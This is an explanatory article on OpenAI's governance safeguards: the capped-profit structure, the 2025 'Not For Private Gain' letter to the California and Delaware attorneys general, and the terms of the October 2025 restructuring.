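# The governance safeguards that Not For Private Gain said OpenAI's restructuring would remove

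## How OpenAI's safeguards worked before the restructuring, 2015 to 2024

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began as a charity in December 2015. From 2019 to October 2025, that charity managed a commercial subsidiary under unusual rules meant to stop the pursuit of profit from deciding how OpenAI built and used its technology. In October 2025, a more conventional company replaced the subsidiary. Six months earlier, the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025) had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the change. More than 30 legal scholars, AI researchers, former OpenAI employees and civil society groups signed the letter, which listed six safeguards they believed the restructuring put at risk.

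All six safeguards served the mission written into OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could fulfill the mission without building AGI itself, because the Charter also counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve that outcome.

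### What the law asks of a charity

A charity has no owners. Its directors manage its assets for a stated purpose and owe that purpose a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put another's interests first. Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, applies this duty strictly. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case that *Not For Private Gain* relies on heavily, the state's supreme court held that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that clearly threatens those goals is outside the charity's legal powers, even if disinterested directors approved it.

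A charity has no shareholders to sue when its directors stray from its purpose, so enforcement falls to the state's attorney general. OpenAI was supervised by the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it held its assets. A few private parties can also sue. In a January 2026 order in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, a federal judge found that California law lets a donor enforce the terms of a gift (FindLaw, *Elon Musk, et al. v. Samuel Altman, et al*, 2026). Ordinary members of the public have no such right, although the charity exists for their benefit.

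A public benefit corporation, which is easy to confuse with a charity, is a for-profit company with shareholders. Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation (Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). A charity's directors must put its charitable purpose first rather than balance it against shareholders' interests.

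### The commercial subsidiary of 2019

The founders set OpenAI up as a charity because they did not want Google, then the leader in the field, to develop AGI. Donors gave $130.5 million, about $38 million of it from Musk. By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could ever pay for the computing power they needed. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, while the others leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI later wrote that in 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would cost on the order of $10 billion, more than seventy times what donors had given.

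In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could take investors' money. It was initially a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, and limited partners contribute money or work for a share of the profits. Investors and employees were the limited partners. The general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025). The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the business through OpenAI GP LLC. Fortune (2025) reported that investors had no vote on management decisions.

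Control of the new subsidiary mattered more because the nonprofit kept little else. An OpenAI representative testified in Musk's case that the nonprofit had moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. After the transfer, the nonprofit's control over the technology depended on its right to manage the subsidiary and on the rights the contracts reserved for it.

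On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained on the forum Hacker News why OpenAI had not simply set up a public benefit corporation. He wrote that OpenAI "needed to custom-write rules" and gave as examples a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control for the nonprofit, none of which the standard form supplied.

### Mission before profit

Investors and employees signed an operating agreement, the contract that governs such a company. Under its central clause, which Frazier reproduces, the duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". A large purple box at the top of the paperwork contained a warning about the terms. OpenAI explained that the Charter came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". If OpenAI had shelved a lucrative model for safety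 reasons, investors would have had little basis for complaint, because they had agreed to those priorities in advance.

The clause bound people inside the company, but the public relied for protection on the directors of the parent charity, who had their own duty to the mission. If the board had let the subsidiary put revenue ahead of the mission, either attorney general could have gone to court. Neither the clause nor the directors' duty specified what the mission required in a particular case, such as how much testing a model needed before release. The board had to judge that, so the decision depended a good deal on who its members were.

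OpenAI allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes in the partnership. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including any decision about payouts to investors or employees. In March 2019 the board had three employees (Brockman, chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and five outsiders, including Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors.

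The test was narrow because it covered only stakes in OpenAI, not other ties. Altman held no equity, so he counted as independent even though he ran the company. Helen Toner, a director until the upheaval of 2023, testified that the board learned only by accident that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund. Heath (2026) published her testimony and other evidence from Musk's lawsuit in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*.

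### The profit cap

A cap limited what each investor could earn, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they invested, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would have returned $5 billion without a cap, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit. As Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* points out, caps this high take effect only if the company does extraordinarily well. OpenAI had that outcome in mind. Brockman wrote in 2019 that, if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world.

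The well-known 100-times cap never applied to everyone. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and said only that it expected lower multiples in later rounds. Its announcement gave no figures for later investors or employees. The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* gathered what outsiders could find: a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was in "single digits now", and 2023 press reports that it would rise by 20% a year, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged.

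Musk's lawsuit has since brought Microsoft's terms into the open. The sums below come from the order on FindLaw; the multiples follow from them.

| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Most it could return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

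The three limits add up to $92 billion. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 gave the same figure as a target return, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). If the annual increase compounds, the largest cap doubles about every four years, so the nonprofit would have been left with much less if OpenAI had succeeded slowly rather than quickly.

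The court record also shows that investors' total returns had to pass a sum "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit shared in what remained. Musk's lawyers put that sum at $261 billion in a filing that Heath excerpts, and wrote that until then the nonprofit would receive 2% of profits, compared with Microsoft's 49%. They were OpenAI's opponents in the case, but their account agrees with the court's order that investors had priority over the nonprofit. These disclosures do not include the individual caps for other later investors or for employees.

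The cap was so high that it would have given the public little money unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. TechCrunch reported in 2019 that some people already thought the structure was "limited" in name only. The filing quotes an internal email in which Microsoft's chief financial officer called the 2019 cap neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Musk told the jury in 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was "really a for-profit". That goes too far for this period, because the cap was only one of the rules and the nonprofit's control did not depend on how high it was.

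### Who would own AGI, and when OpenAI would stop racing

In addition to the cap on profits, a separate rule reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained* quotes a passage from OpenAI's website stating that the nonprofit's board would decide when AGI had been attained. After such a decision, Microsoft would have had no commercial claim on the new system. The nonprofit could have sold access to it, given access away or handed control to a public body, whichever it judged best for humanity.

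At first the AGI exclusion had little effect on Microsoft. The 2019 agreement gave it an exclusive licence to one model for one year, and Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. By 2021 Microsoft could commercialise every model OpenAI developed during the agreement, and by 2023 its rights covered all of OpenAI's intellectual property from before or during the term. AGI was the only remaining exception, so the contract's definition of it became much more important. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a December 2024 report that, under the undisclosed 2023 terms, AGI would be reached only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. If the report is right, the board had much less freedom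 to declare AGI than the website suggested, because a system could outperform people at most work and still not meet the contract's definition.

The last of the six safeguards was OpenAI's commitment in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. OpenAI would decide which projects qualified. It made the commitment because it was concerned that the final stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. An ordinary company could hardly make such a promise, since keeping it might wipe out its shareholders. OpenAI's investors had accepted that risk. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI raised the possibility of merging with a like-minded organisation "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors". Whatever legal force the commitment had came from the operating agreement,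 which ranked the Charter's principles above profit.

### Testimony, dismissal and a new plan

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI's structure "ensures it remains focused on" its long-term mission. He described nonprofit control, the directors' duty to the mission, the independent majority, the profit caps and the reservation of AGI. The stop-and-assist commitment does not appear in the passages the letter quotes, though Altman had named it as an advantage of the structure in a podcast interview that March. He had already shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022, and one stated objective was to remove the nonprofit from "formal control".

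The board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Tasha McCauley, then a director, later testified to several reasons, including that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release and that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without review by the joint safety board. She also agreed that Altman had misrepresented the legal department's view on whether another model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed that review. Investors had no vote on the dismissal, which was how the structure was designed to work.

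The board's dismissal of Altman lasted only days. Microsoft discussed hiring him and most of OpenAI's staff, and an OpenAI executive estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost at least $25 billion. Sutskever, who had supported the dismissal, withdrew his support because he believed "OpenAI would be destroyed". Fortune (2024) reported that Altman returned as chief executive with Microsoft's backing. The directors could legally remove the chief executive, but they could not require the staff or the main investor to stay afterwards.

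A year later, OpenAI's leaders wanted a different structure. Altman told a conference in December 2024 that they had not known OpenAI would become a product company or need so much capital. "If we knew those things, we would have picked a different structure," he said, according to Data Center Dynamics. Investors in the latest funding rounds had added to the pressure by securing the right to get their money back, with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure.

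OpenAI published its restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. It complained mainly that the existing rules did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". Under the plan, the capped-profit company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation, which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares in that corporation, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and hire its own staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science.

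## What the April 2025 letter said would be lost, and why it mattered for safety

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with shares and a grant-making staff, but without the right to run the business. *Not for Private Gain*, a coalition's letter of 17 April 2025 to California attorney general Rob Bonta and Delaware attorney general Kathy Jennings, opposed the plan. The coalition delivered the letter to OpenAI's board the following Tuesday evening, according to NBC DFW, and it became public the next morning, when Goldman (2025) reported on it for Fortune.

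Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, heads the list of signatories. Nine other former employees signed, as did three Nobel laureates: the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Several signatories teach corporate law, including Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard and Michael Dorff of UCLA. They objected that OpenAI had promised to meet a stricter standard than a commercial company, had benefited from that promise, and now wanted to drop it under the kind of pressure the promise was meant to resist. They did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

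The coalition wanted the attorneys general to question OpenAI and stop the restructuring so that the nonprofit kept control. It supplied thirteen questions, including who could act if the new corporation did something clearly harmful to humanity. It also conceded that the existing safeguards had not stopped OpenAI's managers from trying to remove them, so it asked for a stronger board. Under its proposal, most directors would have no direct or indirect interest in the business, a stricter test than the old one, which covered only equity. The board would have its own staff and budget, and any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision to restructure would leave.

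### The six answers

The letter's central table compares the rules of April 2025 with the plan. The answers below are the coalition's own words.

| Safeguard | Today | Proposed restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Leaders owe a fiduciary duty to that purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the excess | Yes | Rumored no |
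| Commitment to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit, for humanity's benefit | Yes | No by default |
| The Charter's stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Unknown |

The two "No" answers had the firmest basis because OpenAI had announced that a Delaware public benefit corporation would run the business, and Delaware law sets out what such a corporation's directors owe and to whom. But the coalition was describing the law's default. In Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, Dorff himself had pointed out that a company's certificate, bylaws and shareholder agreements can tie it to its purpose very firmly or hardly at all. OpenAI had published nothing about those documents.

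The coalition based "Rumored no" on a Reuters report that recent investors had made their money conditional on removing the cap. It could have made the point more strongly, because OpenAI (2024) had already announced "ordinary shares of stock" on "conventional terms", and ordinary shares have no cap on returns.

OpenAI had not said who would own AGI. The coalition inferred "no by default" from the presumption that a corporation owns what it builds. It also cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Microsoft had discussed dropping the clause that excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence.

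The two answers are "Unknown" because OpenAI had not addressed those questions. Press reports conflicted on whether Altman would receive shares, and he denied a rumour of a 7% stake. The coalition added that even if the new corporation adopted the stop-and-assist commitment, it could later abandon it for reasons unrelated to the mission.

### Charity law and its limits

The coalition's legal argument starts from *Oberly v. Kirby*. Delaware's attorney general joined that case to challenge a large share exchange between a family's charitable foundation and a company in which the foundation's directors held stock. The court's rule bars actions that clearly threaten a charity's goals. The coalition argued that OpenAI's nonprofit served its mission mainly by controlling how OpenAI developed AGI. Giving up that control would therefore threaten the mission, so the board had no power to do it.

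The opinion also contains limits that the coalition did not discuss. A court "cannot second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions" by a charity's directors. If independent directors have approved a deal, the attorney general must prove that it was improper, and the judges left open how strict the review would be. The attorney general lost this case because the court found the exchange fair. The judges stated the rule the coalition needed, but they were considering the price of some shares. They did not apply the rule to facts like OpenAI's, where the question was whether a charity could surrender its main activity.

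Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA and did not sign the letter, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. A charity that wants to change its purpose normally needs a court's permission. It must show that the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the new purpose must stay close to the old one. OpenAI's best argument was that its purpose had become impracticable, since it said it could not raise enough money under the nonprofit's control. Chan Loui rejected this because the purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, and OpenAI could pursue that more slowly.

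OpenAI's apparent answer was that it would keep its purpose and change only its activities. Its certificate of incorporation partly supports this, since it lists "conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research" as ways to serve the mission, and a foundation with large shareholdings could fund research. But OpenAI proposed charitable work in health care, education and science, which is harder to connect with the safe development of AGI.

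The directors of a public benefit corporation have much more freedom. They owe the public no duty that a court would enforce, and under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter only shareholders can sue over how they balance profit against other interests. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At OpenAI's April 2025 valuation of $300 billion, 2% was worth about $6 billion.

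Shareholders who could afford to sue would still face a difficult case. Directors meet their duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This test protects directors who delay a product for safety as well as those who release it, which weakens the coalition's warning that shareholders could sue a board for neglecting profit. The test also makes the public benefit easy to satisfy on paper. Professor Dammann of the University of Texas told Engadget that a company with a very broad public purpose "can always defend every decision". The coalition's argument about losing a public enforcer was therefore stronger than its argument about shareholder lawsuits.

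### One risky model under both structures

Suppose OpenAI has a model ready for sale that would earn billions of dollars. Its testers have found that the model sometimes gives useful help to people trying to make a biological weapon, and nobody has fixed the problem.

Under the old structure, the nonprofit's board could refuse to release an AI system. The directors could consider investors' interests only where doing so served the mission, and the investors had signed an agreement accepting that. If the board approved the release, the attorney general of California or Delaware could challenge the decision in court. The state would have to show a clear threat to the mission, because a judge would not intervene over a decision that was merely unwise.

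Under the December 2024 plan, the new corporation's board would decide whether to release the model. It could also refuse, but it would have to weigh the shareholders' lost profit against the danger to the public. If disinterested directors studied the risk and released the model anyway, neither the public nor an attorney general acting for it could sue over how they had weighed the two. Other laws, such as those on dangerous products, would still apply.

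The coalition wrote that only shareholders, who would have strong financial motives, would be able to sue, but the nonprofit was going to be a shareholder too, so it might have been able to intervene. With 2% of the shares, it could have asked a court to enforce the balance, and the attorneys general could have pressed its directors to do so, because the directors would still have owed their duty to the mission. That would have been a poor substitute for control, because the nonprofit would have had to challenge the release under a test that favours the corporation's board, when previously it could have refused permission.

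### Why the safeguards mattered for safety

The coalition took its account of the danger largely from OpenAI. The company warned on its website that a misaligned superintelligent AGI, meaning one whose aims conflict with human interests, "could cause grievous harm to the world". Altman had said in January 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term". Nisan Stiennon, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, told NBC DFW he signed because "OpenAI may one day build technology that could get us all killed."

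If that is the risk, a developer may at some point have to hold back its most valuable product for months, or for good. The rule that profit ranks below the mission legally allowed OpenAI to do this, whatever it cost investors. Because the attorneys general could enforce the duty, the public did not have to rely only on the goodwill of people under commercial pressure. That pressure was already visible in press reports, cited by the coalition, that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a launch date and had cut the time it allowed for testing.

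The profit cap was supposed to weaken the motive to take such risks. Altman said in 2021 that with powerful general-purpose AI "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely". An investor who has reached the cap gains nothing from further sales, so has less reason to push for a hasty launch. But investors were so far below their caps in 2025 that the effect on day-to-day decisions was probably small. The cap mattered more as a limit on concentrated wealth if OpenAI succeeded on the scale it hoped for. Altman had once speculated that a successful AGI company might capture nearly all future value, and said this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

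Ownership of AGI matters separately from the profits because the owner decides whether anyone may use the system at all. The nonprofit could have kept AGI off the market. A company with shareholders would have a strong reason to sell it, and the coalition feared that it might sell to buyers who threatened national security. The coalition compared this with the chipmaker Nvidia's lobbying against American limits on exports to China. It also did not want a commercial company and its investors to hold the great power that ownership would bring.

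An independent majority on the board mattered because directors who stand to gain from a launch are badly placed to judge whether it is safe.

When two developers are close to AGI, each has a reason to skip tests that would let the other finish first. Under the stop-and-assist commitment, OpenAI would end such a race by helping the other developer. OpenAI had told the US government that American AI must prevail over Chinese AI. The coalition replied that OpenAI could serve that goal by honoring the commitment and giving its computing power, staff and technology to another American developer or to the government. But OpenAI judged which projects qualified, so the commitment could end a race only if OpenAI's leaders were willing to concede.

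### Whether money could replace control

The coalition thought no price for the nonprofit's control could be enough, even one set by independent advisers. It asked readers to imagine a nonprofit that existed to make nuclear technology safe and beneficial, and controlled the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1943 the nonprofit sells its control to a company and spends the money on other causes. It can do a lot of good with that money, but it no longer has any say over the bomb.

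The coalition also pointed to a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the state's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey. The court found that even a premium for control would not make up for the loss of control. Courts in Delaware and California do not have to follow that decision. In OpenAI's case there was no sign of a premium, because the plan assigned no value to the control the nonprofit would give up.

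The Manhattan Project comparison has a weakness, because the project had no American rival, while OpenAI had several, as the coalition noted in its answer on China. Controlling one of several leading developers gives a charity much less influence over how AGI turns out, which makes it easier to imagine a price for that control.

Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, also of UCLA, had taken a more flexible position two months earlier in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). They agreed OpenAI could not simply drop its purpose, and they doubted a court would approve the plan. But they thought the nonprofit could stop being the parent company if it received full value, including compensation for lost control. Most of the nonprofit's directors would need to have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners, and its new work would have to include monitoring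 and reporting on AI companies.

Dorff told Engadget he was not sure that any amount of money could let the nonprofit do its job once it had lost control. The hypothetical model with the biological-weapons problem supports his doubt, because a well-funded monitor could warn the public about the model, but only the body in control could stop OpenAI from selling it.

### OpenAI's case for the change

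OpenAI responded that any change would serve "ensuring the broader public can benefit from AI", according to MarketBeat. OpenAI also said that its rivals Anthropic and xAI were public benefit corporations too, but that, unlike them, it would keep a nonprofit arm.

OpenAI's main argument was about competition. Its lawyers made the argument most fully in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a reply to a different group of critics. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer them ordinary equity. Meanwhile, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, and Google $75 billion. The lawyers wrote that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI might end up with companies that had no charitable mission.

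OpenAI did need money. Chan Loui notes that under the terms of its $40 billion funding round of April 2025, OpenAI might have to return $20 billion if it did not restructure by the end of the year. Dorff doubted that a cap of 100 times their investment would deter investors, but that is less persuasive for later rounds, since Microsoft's cap in 2021 was only six times its investment.

The coalition had anticipated the competition argument. It wrote that a structure that puts safety before profit is bound to have competitive disadvantages, and that winning helps the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI gets to AGI first. Given OpenAI's record, the coalition doubted that humanity would be. According to press reports, the company had promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team but not delivered it, and had lobbied privately against regulation that it supported in public.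 In the coalition's view, the best reason to prefer OpenAI to its rivals was its legal duty to humanity, which the restructuring would remove.

The coalition also argued that OpenAI had never explained why simpler shares required ending the nonprofit's control. This point gained support on 5 May 2025, when OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, while the company still moved to conventional equity.

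OpenAI also claimed that the plan would strengthen the nonprofit by making it one of the best-resourced charities in history. The coalition replied that most of this wealth would come from a stake the nonprofit already had. The nonprofit could also make grants under the old structure, and had given away about $2.6 million in its 2023 financial year. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a rich nonprofit doing good works would give the corporation too much freedom to become a "normal company".

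### Critics who thought the safeguards had already failed

Other critics doubted that there was much left to save. Eight days before the coalition's letter, the *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), from a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, argued that OpenAI had "soon abandoned its commitment to its charitable mission". The coalition's own list of broken promises seems to support this view, since they all date from the years when the six safeguards were supposed to be working. The coalition also did not name a model that OpenAI had withheld because of its structure.

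The coalition answered this objection in a footnote, arguing that the old structure at least contained an enforceable commitment, and that if OpenAI had gone beyond it, "the answer is to enforce it." That is a good reason to keep the duty, but enforcement depends on an attorney general who is willing and able to act. Frazier doubts that state attorneys general still have the resources or political will to hold large companies to account, and would prefer Congress to charter leading AI developers directly. Delaware's attorney general had raised much the same concern in *Oberly v. Kirby*, objecting that beneficiaries should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law nevertheless makes enforcement the attorney general's job.

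Well before the coalition's letter, the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called for an inquiry in *California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation*. It argued that if the nonprofit no longer served its purpose, California should dissolve it and pass the value of its assets to other charities, such as foundations for AI ethics and safety. Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, wrote in *As OpenAI Goes For-Profit, 'Conflicted and Compromised' OpenAI Nonprofit Cannot Be Allowed* that the nonprofit was "under the control of For-Profit OpenAI". He wanted the business to pay at least $30 billion to an independent charity working on AI safety and access.

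The reversal of Altman's dismissal in 2023 lends some support to Weissman's diagnosis, and the coalition agreed with it enough to ask that directors be removed. Public Citizen was willing to accept money in place of control because it did not believe this board would ever use its control against the business. The coalition instead wanted to fix the board, because an independent charity with $30 billion would still have had no power to stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

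## What survived and what was lost, May to October 2025

On 5 May 2025, less than three weeks after the date of the coalition's letter, OpenAI (2025) reversed the central part of its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. Board chair Bret Taylor wrote that the directors decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The rest of the plan barely changed. A public benefit corporation, later named OpenAI Group PBC (the PBC), would still replace the capped-profit company, and investors would still get ordinary stock. According to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the finance chief of SoftBank, a Japanese company that had recently invested $30 billion, said that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed".

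### Electing directors or managing the company

The coalition replied on 12 May. In this follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) changed its answers on the mission's priority over profit and on the enforceable duty from "No" to "No by default". It changed its answer on the profit cap from "Rumored no" to "No", because Altman had confirmed that the cap would be removed. The other three answers stayed the same.

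OpenAI had not explained what "control" meant, so the coalition assumed the nonprofit would have enough votes to choose the PBC's directors. Under the old structure the nonprofit managed the company itself and could decide any specific matter, whereas a controlling shareholder usually elects directors and then leaves them to run the business. Delaware's supreme court has called shareholders' control "often latent and indirect in form".

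The nonprofit's directors also could not pass their own duty on to the people they elected, who would have to balance profit against the mission. The coalition argued that if the nonprofit dismissed directors for putting profit first, their replacements would face the same circumstances and might have to make the same choice. That probably overstates the problem, since Delaware's lenient test of directors' decisions would usually let a board follow the mission if it wanted to. But the nonprofit would have had to rely on its appointees wanting to, whereas previously it had a contract that put the mission first.

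The coalition wanted the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, to give directors and officers a primary duty to the mission and the Charter, ahead of shareholders' interests. To make that duty enforceable, it asked that either the nonprofit get at least the powers it had under the old operating agreement, including the power to fire executives, or the certificate set up another enforcer as independent as the attorneys general. It did not ask for the return of the profit cap or the nonprofit's claim to AGI. It called both losses significant but thought the enforceable duty mattered more.

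### OpenAI's letter of 15 May

Three days later, OpenAI's outside lawyers wrote to Bonta, mainly to answer the other group's April petition. They did not discuss the coalition's proposed duty, but they did clarify what control would mean. OpenAI promised that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, that it could remove them "at any time, for any reason", and that its consent would be required to sell the company or change its mission.

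The lawyers also conceded the coalition's main legal point, that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and other affected people. But they wrote that the PBC would operate under the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today". The comparison omits the old company's duty to put the mission before profit, which the lawyers had quoted a few pages earlier.

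They disputed that OpenAI was planning a "conversion". They argued that because the nonprofit would stay in control, there was no sale and no reason to value its assets as if there were one, so Musk's February bid of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit was irrelevant. They also denied that OpenAI had diverted charitable assets, saying the nonprofit had received a stake at an independently assessed fair value when it moved its assets into the subsidiary in 2019. To show that a charity may control a business, they cited the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the company behind the Firefox browser.

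The argument about valuation works only if control is all or nothing. If electing directors is weaker than managing the company, the nonprofit was giving up some control, and that control had value even without a sale. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer in the coalition, told Obsolete that the new powers were "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit still had.

The lawyers linked OpenAI's critics to Musk, who owned a rival company. The coalition responded that none of its signatories worked for a rival and that it had taken no money from any competitor, including Musk.

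### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta and Jennings negotiated with OpenAI until the autumn. In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, they warned the board that its charitable mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce it. Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October (California Attorney General, 2025), and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. The restructuring took effect that same day, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The two documents contain about 20 conditions, some of which OpenAI also wrote into the PBC's certificate.

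In the table, the May answers are the coalition's own words and the last column summarises the agreements and the certificate.

| Safeguard | May 2025 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | No by default | Yes for safety and security decisions, otherwise no |
| Leaders owe an enforceable duty to that purpose | No by default | Yes for the nonprofit's directors, who now control less |
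| Investors' profits have a cap | No | No |
| Majority-independent board | Unknown | Yes, as the PBC's board judges independence |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | No |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Unknown | Adopted with the Charter, but not in the certificate |

### Safety decisions and other decisions

The certificate contains a narrower version of the coalition's remedy. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". For example, when deciding whether to sell a model that sometimes helped people make biological weapons, they could not consider the billions of dollars a delay would cost.

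In decisions the rule does not cover, OpenAI can still weigh profit against its mission. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission. OpenAI could therefore weigh profit when it lobbies against a law on releasing models, even though it may not do so when it releases one. The rule covers everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee decides, but the agreements do not settle whether it covers, for example, how much computing power OpenAI gives its safety researchers.

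That committee is the nonprofit's most direct remaining control over the business. It can require safety measures or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but may not serve as a director. The PBC also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety matters. A board document from September 2024 describes the committee's powers more fully, but OpenAI had not published it when the coalition wrote its statement.

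### Who controls the directors

The nonprofit's Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and the right to remove them. Two thirds of the shareholders can also remove a director, but shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The coalition worried that investors could use this power against directors who took the mission too seriously.

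The current split of shares makes removing a director difficult for now. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit held 26% of the PBC at closing, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for it, so it would fail without Microsoft's support. Even if it succeeded, the nonprofit would choose the replacement.

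A more serious weakness is that the two boards were almost identical. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so most of the people who could dismiss the PBC's directors were PBC directors themselves. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The agreements required a second director to leave the PBC's board within a year, and those on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. They did not give the nonprofit the power to dismiss the chief executive directly, which it had in 2023.

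The attorneys general can still sue if the nonprofit's directors neglect the mission when they use these powers. But the nonprofit controls less of the business, so the states' authority over charities now covers less of it. In return, the states gained specific promises to enforce and regular meetings with OpenAI. The nonprofit must also give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or weaker rights for its Class N stock. Bonta's office could not veto such a change and would have to challenge it in court.

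The requirement for an independent majority applies to the PBC's board. It is stricter in one respect than the old rule, which counted Altman as independent because he held no equity. The new definition excludes all employees and managers, as well as anyone with a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. But the PBC's board decides who qualifies. Obsolete pointed out that Taylor and two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could benefit from its success. If those ties counted, only four of the PBC's eight directors at the time would have been independent, one short of a majority.

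### AGI and the Charter

The nonprofit lost its special right to govern AGI. Under a new contract that OpenAI (2025) announced on the day of the restructuring, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify this. Verification would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to confidential research methods, but not its licence to the models. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that the licence would become non-exclusive and the revenue payments would become "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

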